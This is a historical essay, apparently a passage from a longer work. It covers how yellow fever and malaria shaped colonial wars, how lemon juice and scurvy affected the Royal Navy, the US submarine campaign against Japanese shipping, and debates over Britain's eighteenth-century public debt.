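The rule that Europeans sickened within about six weeks was fairly accurate, but Vernon and Wentworth could learn little from it except to hurry. They blamed the climate and neglected diet, sanitation and drinking water, which they could have improved. Dysentery, scurvy and thirst had weakened the troops before the fever arrived, and Chapman thinks this made the fever much deadlier. When the army left, it carried its empty water barrels back on board with mosquitoes breeding in them.

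### Havana, 1762

Twenty-one years later, Admiral George Pocock and 14,000 men besieged Havana, the last port of call for Spain's treasure ships. This time the Spanish governor surrendered after nine weeks, just as yellow fever was taking hold among the British.

Luck had a lot to do with it. In *Roundtable Review of Mosquito Empires* (Hamblin, Brady and colleagues, 2011), the historian Lisa Brady notes that June and July were unusually dry that year, which slowed the epidemic. Reinforcements from North America, due in May, did not arrive until late July. Had they come on time, they would have been as sick as everyone else, so the delay gave Pocock healthy men when he most needed them.

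The epidemic then destroyed the victorious army. The Navy Records Society's *The Siege and Capture of Havana 1762* counts 5,366 men lost between June 7 and October 18, of whom 4,708 died of disease. These figures are close to McNeill's 1999 estimate that shortly after the conquest 41% of the force had died and another 37% were ill. His 2016 article gives 10,000 dead, which is closer to the combined number of dead and sick. Britain could not use Havana as a base for further conquests and returned it to Spain in the peace of 1763.

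### Malaria and Cornwallis's army

In the American Revolutionary War, malaria gave the rebels a similar but weaker advantage. People can catch malaria many times and build up resistance with each bout, so adults from the southern colonies coped with it better than soldiers from Britain or Germany. The rice fields of the Carolina coast were ideal for the mosquitoes that carry it. The British occupied Charleston in 1780, and that summer more than half of Lord Cornwallis's army fell sick. Cinchona bark relieved the symptoms, but it came from South America, and Britain could not get enough.

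Cornwallis understood the pattern well enough to act on it. In April 1781 he wrote that he could hope to protect his troops from the sickness that had nearly ruined them the previous autumn only by moving inland. His superior in New York ordered him back towards the sea, and he dug in among swampy creeks at Yorktown, Virginia. According to *Mosquito Revolutions* (McNeill, 2013), 54% of his men were dead or sick by the time he surrendered in October. Only about 500 had been killed or wounded in action. American and French troops had arrived in September, too late in the season for many of them to fall ill before the siege ended.

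Malaria probably hastened Cornwallis's surrender, but a French fleet had already cut him off from supplies and rescue. In the roundtable, the historian Paul Sutter questions whether we can be sure that resistance to malaria explains why the British suffered more, since other conditions in the two armies differed.

### From acts of God to a plan of war

According to McNeill, participants in these wars regarded the epidemics as acts of God, but they also noticed that the worst ones came with the rains. By the 1690s, some fifty years after the first epidemic, strategists in Europe knew that an expedition did best if it reached the Caribbean between December and May. Expeditions often arrived too late because ships and food were delayed and men avoided enlisting if they thought they were bound for the West Indies. The Admiralty in London seems not to have worried much about the losses and kept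 sending fresh crews.

Spain had more reason to study the pattern, and by the 1760s it had planned its defences around it. The Spanish combined strong fortifications with local militia and with regular troops who had survived some years in the region. Silvestre Abarca, a military engineer, expected disease to start weakening an attacker in the second week of a siege. In 1779 José de Gálvez, who ran Spain's colonial administration, listed the dangerous climate among the things that would ruin an invading army.

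At Veracruz, on the Mexican coast, senior commanders went further and concluded that the best defence was to let an enemy land and stay in the port while their own troops held the mountain passes inland. But the city's merchants wanted their property protected and had enough influence to make the army garrison the port. The army had to use men from the highlands, who had no more immunity than the British. In the worst year, 1799, half of the newcomers in the garrison died.

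Some observers also noticed that surviving a spell in the region protected people later. John Gabriel Stedman, a Scot who fought for the Dutch against communities of escaped slaves in Surinam in the 1770s, wrote that no officer or soldier who had served in the West Indies before had died. Of nearly 1,200 men, he could remember only one marine who had escaped sickness. Stedman could not have said how earlier service protected the men.

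The leaders of the Haitian Revolution used this kind of knowledge most effectively. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791, and Britain sent an army to stop the revolt from spreading. A British army doctor warned that two-thirds of the soldiers would be dead within a year. McNeill's 1999 article put British deaths there at about 50,000, but his later work lowers the figure to about 15,000 of 23,000 men, mostly from yellow fever. Britain withdrew in 1798.

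Napoleon then sent a French army to retake the colony. Toussaint Louverture, who led the former slaves, had worked in a hospital and had earlier signed his letters as *médecin général*, or chief doctor. In 1802 the French captured a letter in which he told one of his generals that, while "waiting for the rainy season which will rid us of our enemies", their forces should burn and destroy whatever the French might use. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, his lieutenant and successor, told his followers that the French would do well at first, but "soon they will fall ill and die like flies". France sent more than 60,000 men, of whom over 50,000 died of disease and about 1,000 in combat. Haiti became independent in 1804.

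Both men said this before the outcome was known, and their plan required little understanding of the disease. Toussaint knew which army would fall ill and in which season, which was reason enough to avoid a decisive battle and wait. Nobody established the role of mosquitoes until about a century later.

### How much the fevers decided

McNeill expected readers to accuse him of mosquito determinism. He answers in the book's opening chapter that the diseases "governed the probabilities of success and failure" but did not determine who won. People still had to create the conditions for the diseases to spread, by planting sugar, importing slaves and sending armies. Later, others had to rebel and fight in a way that gave the fever time to spread among enemy troops.

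Sutter accepts the broad argument but finds too much guesswork in the details. For example, McNeill suggests that El Niño weather worsened some epidemics by helping mosquitoes breed, but he cites El Niño when the dates match and never compares all the known epidemics with all the known El Niño years. Sutter also suspects that asking how disease shaped the Haitian Revolution, instead of why the revolution succeeded, makes disease look more important than it was. McNeill replied that viruses leave no documents, so historians who refuse to speculate must leave large parts of the past blank. He compared himself to astronomers who infer dark matter from its pull on visible matter. He conceded that a study of one war could have weighed every cause, but said it would have missed a pattern that lasted for centuries.

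That pattern is his best evidence, and it extends beyond the famous disasters. Between 1701 and 1713 France and Britain mounted 19 cruises or expeditions in the American tropics, and disease hampered or destroyed at least 14 of them. Comparisons with other times and places also support it. In 1655, before yellow fever was firmly established in the region, an English force of about 7,000 took Jamaica in a week, although 47% of the troops were dead by November. Very few of the roughly fifty invasions attempted after that succeeded. Around the Indian Ocean, where there was malaria but no yellow fever, European besiegers often won. Yellow fever looks decisive for the long series of wars, though historians can reasonably doubt whether it decided any one siege. Peace treaties also mattered, because they usually returned captured ports to their former owners.

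### A wrong explanation of immunity

Many Europeans knew that Africans in the Caribbean seldom died of yellow fever, and concluded that Black people were immune by nature. Britain acted on this belief. *Medical Necessity and the Founding of the West India Regiments* (Lockley, 2020) argues that a 1793 outbreak of a new strain pushed the government into raising regiments of Black soldiers two years later. McNeill himself wrote in 1999 that people of West African descent "almost certainly" inherit partial immunity, in addition to whatever they gain from surviving the disease.

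The historian Mariola Espinosa, in *The Question of Racial Immunity to Yellow Fever in History and Historiography*, rejects this. She argues that deaths in the Caribbean can't settle the matter because nearly all the Africans arriving there had already had the disease as children. Places where Black and white residents had similar histories of exposure are more informative. When yellow fever struck Philadelphia in 1793 after an absence of more than thirty years, it killed about 240 of some 2,500 Black residents, or nearly 10%, and about 7% of the whole population. In New Orleans in 1853, yellow fever caused about the same share of deaths among African Americans as among white people born in the city. Among white people born elsewhere, a death was five to eighteen times more likely to be due to yellow fever. In Nigeria in 1986 and 1987, the disease killed about a third of the estimated 30,000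 people who fell ill.

The main argument for inherited immunity was an analogy with malaria, which has made protective genes such as the sickle-cell trait common in parts of Africa. Espinosa replies that malaria kills many children before they can have children of their own, so genes that protect against it spread. Yellow fever is mild in childhood and gives lifelong immunity, so where it is always present, a protective gene would make little difference to whether people survive to have children.

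In his 2010 book, McNeill wrote that inherited immunity "probably does exist" but that his argument did not need it. In a 2013 lecture, he said that it probably does not exist. Espinosa's case against inherited immunity is stronger than the case for it, but it does not undermine McNeill's account of the wars, because immunity acquired in childhood is enough to explain them.

The mistaken belief did harm at the time. During the Philadelphia epidemic, the physician Benjamin Rush urged the city's Black residents to nurse the sick because he thought they were safe. He later admitted that many had caught the disease and died. In 1815, a shipload of Black recruits from Sierra Leone reached Barbados to join the West India Regiments and suffered a yellow fever epidemic. The belief had seemed reliable while nearly everyone it described had already survived the disease and so was immune.

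### The discovery of the mosquito's role

Cuban rebels were among the last to benefit from yellow fever. In their war of independence from Spain, which began in 1895, their general Máximo Gómez credited his victory to "three invincible generals: June, July, and August". Within a few years, medical researchers had shown that mosquitoes spread the disease. The United States, which had entered the war in 1898 and then occupied Cuba, began destroying the breeding sites of *Aedes aegypti*. William Gorgas, the army doctor who led that campaign, did the same in Panama during the building of the canal. People born in the region lost an advantage they had held for about two centuries when outsiders learned how it worked.

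## Supply at sea: lemon juice in the Royal Navy and submarines against Japan

A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, and any sailor who lived for a few months on salt meat and biscuit might get it. Gums rot, old wounds reopen, and without fresh food the patient eventually dies. Survivors of yellow fever are immune for life, but a man who recovered from scurvy ashore could fall ill again on his next voyage. Scurvy therefore limited how long any navy could keep its ships at sea, until the British found a way to extend that limit in the 1790s.

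### Lind's trial and the order of 1795

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, while sulphuric acid and vinegar did little good. Lind published the result in a treatise that went through several editions. The BBC's *James Lind* mentions French and German translations, so Britain's rivals could read about the trial as easily as the Admiralty could.

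The Admiralty took 48 years to act on it. Meanwhile, Lind became chief physician at Haslar, the large naval hospital near Portsmouth, where he kept records of his patients. In his first two years there, according to the James Lind Library, 1,146 of the 5,743 people he saw had scurvy, or one in five. In 1780 the Channel Fleet landed 2,400 cases at Haslar after a cruise of only six weeks. Lloyd (1963) gives that figure and adds that captains let a man ashore only when he was very ill, so many milder cases probably stayed on board. He comes close to blaming the loss of the American colonies on the delay, which seems too much to attribute to one disease.

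The delay had some understandable causes. Dozens of remedies had supporters, and the physicians who reviewed them had often never treated a case of scurvy. Lind recommended boiling the juice down to a syrup so that it would keep, but the heat destroyed much of the vitamin C, so anyone who tested the syrup could honestly report that it did not work. Even Lind thought that damp air was a major cause of the disease.

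Gilbert Blane, who became physician to the West Indies fleet in 1779, found that nine parts of lemon juice mixed with one part of alcohol kept well and still cured scurvy. In 1795 he and another naval doctor, Thomas Trotter, got the Admiralty to supply the whole fleet with lemon juice. Each sailor received three-quarters of an ounce a day, and the navy had to obtain more than 50,000 gallons.

Scurvy then almost disappeared from the fleet. By 1806 Haslar was treating only a handful of cases a year. Blane later compared naval hospital admissions from 1779 to 1814 and found that sailors' health had improved greatly. Lemon juice doesn't explain all of that improvement, because the navy was also improving its food and making other health reforms, as Harrison points out in *Scurvy on sea and land*. The fall in scurvy itself is much easier to attribute to the juice, because the disease has only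 one cause.

### What the blockade owed to lemons

Britain blockaded French ports for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, keeping squadrons off the coast for months at a time. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives lemon juice most of the credit for doubling the time a ship could stay at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Influence of Scurvy upon Maritime History* (1940) quotes Robert Finlayson, a naval surgeon of the Napoleonic wars, who reported that some of the most experienced officers at the time thought the blockade would have been impossible if the navy had not first overcome scurvy.

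They probably overstated it. In 1759 Admiral Edward Hawke kept a fleet off Brest for about six months with hardly any scurvy by having live cattle, vegetables and beer sent out to it. That worked for one fleet close to home, but doing the same for every squadron for twenty years would have cost far more and failed whenever the weather kept the supply ships in port. So Britain could have blockaded France without lemon juice, but probably with fewer ships and more gaps for the French to slip through. Either way it had to pay for the ships, which it did partly by borrowing.

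Lemon juice helped Britain mainly by removing a handicap. The British fleet blockading Brest could not eat fresh food every day, as the French fleet in port could. The French had Lind's book, but they had less reason to act on it because their sailors spent more time near fresh food.

Lemon juice is therefore only a partial case of an unrecognized advantage. Naval doctors had recommended citrus for decades, and by Finlayson's time senior officers understood what it had done for the blockade. But the Admiralty had underrated the remedy for most of the previous half-century, and nobody in any navy knew why it worked.

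### From lemons to limes

Many doctors believed that the acid in lemons cured scurvy. Lind's trial counted against this, because sulphuric acid and vinegar had failed, but the theory was still held after his death. In the 1860s the navy changed from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the West Indies. As BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* explains, people thought limes were more acidic and so expected them to work better. But limes contain much less vitamin C than lemons, and the juice the navy issued had often stood exposed to the air, which weakened it further.

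Hardly anyone noticed at first that the juice had lost most of its protective effect, because steamships had shortened voyages and few crews went without fresh food for long enough to get scurvy. The men of a naval expedition that left for the Arctic in 1875 drank lime juice through the winter, but scurvy still broke out badly enough to send them home early.

Even then the result was hard to interpret. Doctors still listed fatigue, bad weather and low spirits among the causes of scurvy, as Harrison describes, so they could blame those instead of the juice. Some began to doubt that citrus had ever worked. The navy could test the strength of a bottle of juice only by giving it to sailors on a long voyage and seeing whether they got scurvy. Chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930, more than 180 years after Lind's trial.

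The rule "give the men citrus juice" had worked reliably while the juice came from lemons and was reasonably fresh. Limes also satisfied the rule, and only someone who knew about vitamin C could have seen that switching to them mattered.

### Two navies preparing for the same battle

In the Second World War, American submarines cut off most of Japan's supplies, although the United States Navy had trained them mainly to scout for its battleships. Both navies expected the war to be decided by one battle between their main fleets.

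American officers had planned for war with Japan for decades under the name War Plan Orange. Hoffman's *America Adapting* describes three phases, in which the fleet would seize island bases, defeat the Japanese fleet, and then blockade Japan until its economy collapsed. The Naval War College played 136 war games between the world wars, 127 of them against Japan, and submarines seem to have had a significant part in only five. In exercises at sea, submarines kept falling behind because they made 12 knots and the fleet made 17 to 20. Commanders also believed that aircraft could easily spot submarines, and they taught crews to hide.

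American planners knew that Japan could not survive without imports, but they failed to see that submarines could start the blockade on the first day of the war, before either side had won a fleet battle.

Japan's leaders knew about the dependence too. They went to war largely to get oil from the Dutch East Indies after the United States stopped selling it to them. Okazaki and Okubo (2024), in *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s*, report that in October 1941 the military forecast merchant shipping losses of 800,000 to 1 million tons a year. Just before the war a naval officer, Atsushi Oi, tried to persuade his colleagues that getting the oil home would be harder than capturing it, but they weren't interested.

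Japan's leaders also had doubts about a long war. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a Japanese naval monograph, records that on November 1, 1941, the navy minister warned that shortages would begin to weaken the fleet if fighting went into a third year. The navy put its strength at about three-quarters of the American navy's and expected this to fall to about half in 1943 and to 30% or less in 1944. A country that expects to grow relatively weaker has a reason to attack early, as Fearon argued, and the navy concluded that it must seek a decisive battle as soon as possible, a plan in which escorting cargo ships had little place.

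Some Japanese officers also assumed that American submarines, like their own, would leave merchant ships alone, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II*. They had some grounds for this, because the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which the United States had signed, restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, quotes an American submarine commander, Dick Voge, who found the order to sink merchant ships without warning "as startling as the Japanese attack". If American commanders didn't expect the campaign, Japanese planners could hardly have been sure of it.

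### When each side changed its mind

The American order went out within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Okazaki and Okubo attribute the change partly to the damage the Pacific Fleet had just suffered. But Hoffman shows that the navy's leaders had been discussing such a campaign for about a year, which explains how they could order it so fast. Still, they had done almost nothing to prepare the crews.

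The torpedoes often failed. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance had never tested the new warhead by firing one with a live charge, because it wanted to save money and keep the design secret. The torpedoes ran at least 11 feet too deep, the magnetic device meant to set them off under a ship's keel often went off early, and the firing pin jammed on a direct hit. When crews complained, the bureau blamed their aim. Submarine officers had to find the faults themselves, at one point by firing torpedoes into a Hawaiian cliff. In 1942 American submarines sank 180 ships, about as many as German submarines were sinking in two months.

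Even after ordering attacks on all Japanese shipping, the US Navy prioritized warships as targets. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947), part of the official post-war assessment, found that the navy did not specifically direct submarines to hunt oil tankers until 1944. According to the report, Japan's fuel shortage might have become acute a year earlier if submarines had concentrated on the tankers' routes from mid-1942.

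| Date | United States | Japan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | Orders unrestricted submarine warfare | | Hoffman |
| April 1942 | | Assigns the first naval units to escort merchant ships | Naval Submarine League |
| May 1942 | | Adopts a plan to mass-produce merchant ships under the navy | Okazaki and Okubo |
| July 1943 | Disables the magnetic exploder | | Hoffman |
| October 1943 | Has reliable torpedoes and sends out its first submarine group | | Hoffman |
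| November 1943 | | Creates a central command for escorts | Okazaki and Okubo |
| March 1944 | | Begins systematic convoys | Holwitt |
| 1944 | Directs submarines to seek out tankers | | Strategic Bombing Survey |

At the opening of Japan's escort command, the chief of the naval staff compared its creation to calling the doctor when the patient was already critically ill. He was right that it came late. Japan had forecast losing at most 250,000 tons of cargo ships a quarter. Losses stayed within that forecast for the first half of 1942, then reached 300,000 to 400,000 tons a quarter later that year and more than 600,000 in the third quarter of 1943.

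In *The loss of Japanese vessels during the first half of the Pacific War*, Sakaguchi disputes the view that the Japanese navy was negligent. He argues that many of the ships lost before April 1943 were carrying troops and supplies to the front. On the routes that brought raw materials home, submarines sank fewer ships than Japan had expected. The larger problem was that the army and navy kept requisitioning ships to replace their losses. He concludes that Japan did not need a special escort command until the spring of 1943 and set one up at about the right time.

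Sakaguchi is persuasive about what the Japanese navy could see, and Holwitt's account suggests why it saw so little of the submarine threat. American torpedoes were failing so often that Japanese merchant sailors said a torpedoed tanker would not sink. The low losses of 1942 were therefore a poor guide to what the same submarines could do with working torpedoes, and Japan had no way of knowing when the Americans would fix them. Escort ships and trained crews take a long time to produce, so a navy that waits for its losses to rise before preparing them starts too late.

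*Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons*, a post-war American report, found that Japan's high command had considered almost every advanced method of fighting submarines. The investigators were struck by how little of this it had put into practice.

### The tonnage and what it decided

Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and built, captured or requisitioned another 4.1 million. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) calculated that 8.9 million tons of this had been sunk or put out of action by the end of the war, and attributed 54.7% of that to submarines. *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*, the official tables compiled for the American army and navy, counts only ships that sank. It attributes 1,113 merchant ships to American submarines, totaling 4.78 million of the 8.62 million tons sunk, or 55.5%. The U.S.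 Navy's *US Navy at War* had put the submarines' share at nearly two-thirds as "a conservative estimate", but the two detailed counts agree closely and deserve more trust.

Most of the sinkings came late in the war. Including warships, the submarines sank 180 ships in 1942, 335 in 1943, 603 in 1944 and 190 in 1945, when few targets remained. Hoffman also gives annual tonnages, but they add up to about 6.4 million, a million more than the official total for merchant ships and warships, so it is safer to rely on the ship counts.

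Japan made the losses worse by wasting the shipping capacity it had left. The army, the navy and the civilian authorities ran separate fleets, and empty ships passed each other going in opposite directions. Imports of sixteen major commodities fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945. By the spring of 1945, Japan was giving up imports of industrial raw materials to bring in food and salt. After the surrender, the Japanese cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat. The submarine force that caused most of the shipping losses made up about 1.6% of the American navy's personnel.

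Japan would very probably have lost even without the submarine campaign. The Strategic Bombing Survey put its economic potential at about a tenth of America's and concluded that it was doomed once its first victories failed to bring peace. The submarines had more effect on how soon Japan lost and what condition it was in by then. Some experts later argued that the blockade alone would have forced a surrender, without the last invasions or the atomic bombs. Nobody can test that claim, and Holwitt thinks it may be exaggerated.

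Like lemon juice, submarines are only a partial case of an advantage that neither side recognized. Both sides knew that Japan depended on its ships, and American plans had always ended with a blockade. People had thought about the question, but most misjudged how much submarines could do and how early. A few, like Oi, had the answer in 1941.

The Americans went on underestimating the effects of attacking Japanese shipping even after the campaign had succeeded. Land-based Army aircraft flew only 1.5% of their combat missions against shipping. By April 1945 the United States had enough bombers within range to cut Japan's few main railway lines, which were almost the only transport the country had left, but it never mounted a sustained attack on them. The Survey's transport specialists blamed this partly on "a failure to realize the full effects" of the shipping losses. Their specialty may have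 inclined them to think transport important, but they had also seen Japan's own records, which the wartime planners had not.

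## British public debt in the wars with France

Britain could not pay for its war effort, including its fleet, out of each year's taxes, so it borrowed. It fought seven major wars against France between 1689 and 1815, and for much of that time some of the best-informed people in Britain thought the debt was ruining the country.

### How the loans worked

The system began soon after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the Catholic king James II with William III, who took England into war with France. In the winter of 1692–93 Parliament borrowed £1 million. *The History of the English Debt* describes how Parliament set aside duties on beer and other liquors to pay the lenders. They received 10% a year until 1700 and 7% after that. The rate was high because James might return, and he was unlikely to repay people who had lent money to fight him.

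At first the government usually pledged the revenue from a tax for a few years, hoping to repay the loan with interest. Adam Smith explains in "Of Public Debts", a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that these taxes kept falling short. Parliament extended them several times, and between 1711 and 1717 it made most of them permanent and used them to pay only the interest. A lender who wanted his money back could sell his bond. The philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of Public Credit* (1752) that a merchant could sell such securities, or pledge them to a banker, in a quarter of an hour.

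Lenders also had political reasons to trust the promise. Parliament voted the taxes, and many wealthy families represented in Parliament owned part of the debt. *National Debt and Political Allegiance in Eighteenth-Century Britain* (Weber, 2022) shows that people noticed this early. In 1711 Jonathan Swift, writing for the Tories, complained that William's government had borrowed in order to give its lenders a reason to defend it.

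As trust grew, the cost of borrowing fell. O'Brien (2006), in *Mercantilist Institutions for the Pursuit of Power with Profit*, reports that the interest on the government's loans from the Bank of England and the South Sea Company fell from 6% to 5% in 1717, 4% in 1727, 3.5% in 1750 and 3% in 1757. The government could repay these loans at face value, so when market rates dropped it could threaten to borrow elsewhere and pay off anyone who refused a lower rate. At 3% instead of 6%, a tax that brings in £3 million a year covers the interest on £100 million of debt instead of £50 million.

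French borrowing is harder to sum up in one rate, because the crown sold life annuities, bonds that it repaid by lottery, and short-term bills drawn on its tax collectors. When too many bills piled up, as in 1759, 1770 and 1788, it forced their holders to take long-term debt instead. Smith reported that French state bills had sometimes sold for 60% or 70% less than their face value, although English bills had also sold at steep discounts in the 1690s. Hume, however, wrote that Louis XV had recently borrowed as cheaply as Parliament, allowing for the difference in ordinary interest rates between the two countries. By Napoleon's time, Britain clearly had the better credit. *British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars* finds that Britain could still borrow at fairly low rates, while France had lost its reputation and had to depend on taxes.

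### How much Britain borrowed

The first and last figures in the table below are O'Brien's, and those from 1697 to 1775 are Smith's. The figures for 1793 and 1802 come from *On the Loans raised by Mr. Pitt, 1793-1801* and leave out short-term bills.

| Date | Point in the wars | Debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1685–88 | Reign of James II | Under 2 |
| 1697 | End of William III's war with France | 21.5 |
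| 1714 | After the War of the Spanish Succession | 53.7 |
| 1739 | After a long peace | 47.0 |
| 1748 | End of the War of the Austrian Succession | 78.3 |
| 1764 | After the Seven Years' War | 139.5 |
| 1775 | Start of the American War | 129.1 |
| 1793 | Start of war with revolutionary France | 238 |
| 1802 | Peace of Amiens | 574 |
| After 1815 | After the Napoleonic Wars | 854 |

The last figure was 2.7 times the national income. It is higher than the amount the government had received, because in wartime the government often sold bonds below their face value. If it sold a £100 bond paying 3% for £60, it added £100 to the recorded debt and paid £3 a year, a true rate of 5%.

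The British state spent up to 85% of what it borrowed between 1688 and 1815 on wars. According to the University of Oxford's *The British Fiscal-Military State During the American War of Independence*, loans covered about 75% of the extra wartime spending in Britain's three eighteenth-century wars before the American War, and taxes covered only 20% of it in the American War. One reason to borrow was that loans raised money faster than taxes. Adam Smith pointed out that a new tax brought in nothing for ten or twelve months, while a fleet needed food and ammunition at once.

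Britain repaid little of this debt. By Smith's figures, the debt fell by £8.3 million during seventeen years of peace before 1739, then rose by £31.3 million in less than nine years of war. *British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars* refers to peacetime surpluses that paid off the debts of each war, which these figures don't support. Britain's good reputation came from paying the interest on time.

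### The predictions of ruin

Hume wrote that either the nation must destroy public credit "or public credit will destroy the nation". He expected governments to go on borrowing until they had pledged every tax the country could bear. Then, in some war or rebellion, a new loan would fail. Ministers would seize the money set aside in the Exchequer for the next interest payment, promising to put it back. Credit would collapse, ruining thousands of lenders. Hume called this the "natural death" of public credit. He feared a "violent death" more, in which Parliament protected the lenders, could not afford to defend the country, and left both to a foreign conqueror.

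He recognized that borrowing had helped Britain in war, and wrote of the "prodigious power" the country had recently exerted, which exceeded its own natural strength and even that of the greatest empires. But he called this extravagance the abuse that had put the country in danger.

Smith expected Europe's debts to "probably ruin" all its great nations in the long run. Borrowing had weakened Genoa, Venice, Spain, France and the Dutch Republic, and he asked why Britain alone should escape. His argument was reasonable given the cases he had. He admitted that Britain seemed to carry easily a debt that nobody fifty years earlier had believed it could support, but he warned against assuming it could bear much more. The debt was then about £129 million, and it later grew to more than six times that.

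Smith's forecast was wrong, but part of his argument still stands. He argued that people who had to pay the whole cost of a war in taxes would soon tire of it, so wars would be shorter and governments would start fewer. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason for a citizen to dislike the debt. But it also means that borrowing let Britain fight for longer, an advantage over an enemy that had to stop sooner.

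These fears affected policy. *The present state of the nation*, a British pamphlet published after the Seven Years' War, argued that the defeated powers would recover sooner than Britain because they had been unable to borrow as much and so needed lower taxes. It proposed that every part of the empire help pay for defence. George Grenville, prime minister from 1763 to 1765, believed that Britain would sink under its debt unless the American colonies took on part of it. His attempt to tax them helped cause a war that added about £100 million to the debt and lost Britain the colonies.

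In 1786 William Pitt the Younger set up a sinking fund to pay off the debt. It bought back bonds with £1 million a year from surplus taxes and used the interest on those bonds to buy more. His papers contain a calculation that this might clear the debt in 35 years if the government borrowed nothing else. War came in 1793, the surplus disappeared, and until 1815 the government sold new bonds while it bought back old ones, which could not reduce what it owed. The buybacks may still have reassured lenders, so fear of the debt probably helped keep British credit sound.

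The predictions continued for decades. In 1776 Thomas Paine urged the American colonies to take on a national debt because it would unite them. Twenty years later, in *The Decline and Fall of the English System of Finance*, he looked for signs that the British system was nearing its end. In 1798 Immanuel Kant wrote that he was confident in Hume's "heroic medicine". *The rhapsody of public debt* (2010), a study of Hume's ideas about deliberate state bankruptcy, opens with Kant's remark.

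By the mid-nineteenth century, the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay could mock the predictions of bankruptcy. He wrote that wise men had announced it at every stage of the debt's growth, yet it had remained as remote as ever. According to Chancellor's summary in *Heed history's warnings on government debt*, Macaulay explained that the pessimists had treated the state like a private debtor, although most of its creditors were its own citizens, and had "greatly underrated the strength by which the burden was to be borne". The economy had grown, so the same debt was easier to bear.

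Macaulay wrote with hindsight and made the outcome look safer than it was. Fear of a Jacobite and French invasion caused a run on the Bank of England in 1745. During the American War, uncertain lenders demanded better terms. In 1797 the Bank stopped exchanging its notes for gold, and it did not fully resume until after the wars with France.

Hume still has defenders. Chancellor calls his timing "disastrous" but his principles sound, and *David Hume on Public Credit* reads the essay as deliberate worst-case thinking. That reading is hard to reconcile with Hume's claim that these events were "not very remote" and that reason could foresee them almost as clearly as anything in the future. He did refuse to name a date, writing in a note that he would have guessed about half a century if earlier prophecies of the same kind had not already failed. *David Hume and Public Debt* (Laursen and Coolidge,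 1994) traces his worries back to 1741, when the debt was £48.8 million. If his warning had led Britain to cancel its debts in 1752, it would have had to find new lenders four years later for the Seven Years' War.

### What the French thought

Isaac de Pinto, a Dutch writer on finance, was in Paris in 1761, when France was losing the Seven Years' War. He recalled in *An Essay on Circulation and Credit, in Four Parts* that many people there believed England had no resources left despite its victories, and expected it to go bankrupt at any minute. French writers had also wrongly thought that Britain's lenders could demand their capital back, which would have exposed Britain to a sudden crisis. The lenders were entitled only to interest.

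De Pinto was not a neutral witness. He took credit for correcting the mistake, and the East India Company later gave him a pension of £500 a year for a service during the peace negotiations. But he wrote the first part of the essay before the peace, and his English translator also complained that the French knew little about British finances.

O'Brien writes that other European states envied and feared the British debt as much as the British navy. A French minister could envy the money Britain was raising and still expect its system of borrowing to collapse. The historian Manuela Albertone finds that the French were slow to catch up on financial subjects and had particular trouble seeing how public debt connected economics with politics.

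Understanding Britain's system would not have been enough for France to copy it. In 1767 the economist Sir James Steuart argued that public credit was dangerous in a monarchy where landowners held most of the power. He thought it would create a group of wealthy creditors to rival the landowners, taxpayers would quarrel with the creditors who received their taxes as interest, and the loans would become unsafe. *On the Dangers of Public Credit for France's Monarchy* (2020) discusses how his French translator presented this argument in 1789 as a forecast of the Revolution. France would have needed something like the British Parliament to make the same promises believable, and its kings did not want one. Britain had copied France at least once. In 1719 it followed a French scheme for exchanging government debt for company shares, and both countries had a financial crash in 1720.

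Napoleon also thought British credit was a weak point. *British Credit in the Last Napoleonic War* (Cunningham, 1910) uses French pamphlets and Napoleon's letters to examine whether he meant his trade decrees as an attack on that credit. After he tightened his blockade of British trade in 1808, exchange rates between Britain and the Continent swung violently, but the price of the British government's 3% bonds stayed stable.

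### Isaac de Pinto's defence of the debt

Weber shows that defenders of the debt were a minority in Britain. Those who wrote before de Pinto included the Irish bishop George Berkeley and the French writer Jean-François Melon, whose book came out in 1734, about forty years after the first long-term loan. De Pinto gave the fullest defence. He compared England to a man in excellent health who knows no anatomy and panics when somebody suggests he has a hidden disease. He said of earlier writers on the subject, "They have seen the effects, and have always been ignorant of the causes."

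He was right about some of the causes. The capital never fell due, so there was no single date on which having to repay it could bring the government down. He also explained that bond prices fell during a war because the government was asking for a great deal of money at once, and so had to pay perhaps half a per cent more. This did not mean that credit had failed, which would have happened only if nobody would lend on any terms.

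De Pinto's other main argument, that each loan made the country richer, was weaker. He reasoned that much of the £12 million borrowed in 1760 was spent at home and so stayed in the country, while the lenders also gained £12 million in bonds. Smith, answering an unnamed author who held this view, wrote that the lenders' money had existed before the loan and could have gone into trade or manufacturing. A lender who sold his bond got his capital back only by taking it from somebody else. Smith was right on this point, because a bond is an asset to its owner and an equal burden on taxpayers. De Pinto was right that the debt made Britain stronger in war, though partly for a mistaken reason. Smith understood the cost of the debt better but misjudged how much debt Britain could bear.

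### Credit, taxes and the navy

Lenders trusted Britain because it could collect taxes, and many historians consider this a more fundamental advantage than its ability to borrow. O'Brien calls the debt only one part of a combined financial, fiscal and naval strategy. Tax revenue rose much faster than national income, so growing trade alone cannot explain the increase. Parliament was willing to vote the taxes, and the government had officials who could collect them. Some taxes were also hard to evade. Hume noted that malting and brewing took too long to hide from a tax collector.

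Credit, taxes, trade and the navy also depended on one another. The navy protected trade, duties on trade helped pay the interest, and prompt payment of interest brought in the loans that paid for the navy. They are therefore hard to rank by importance. But if loans covered three-quarters of the extra cost of a war, fighting the same war without them would have required four times as much extra tax, most of it immediately, which no Parliament of the time is likely to have approved.

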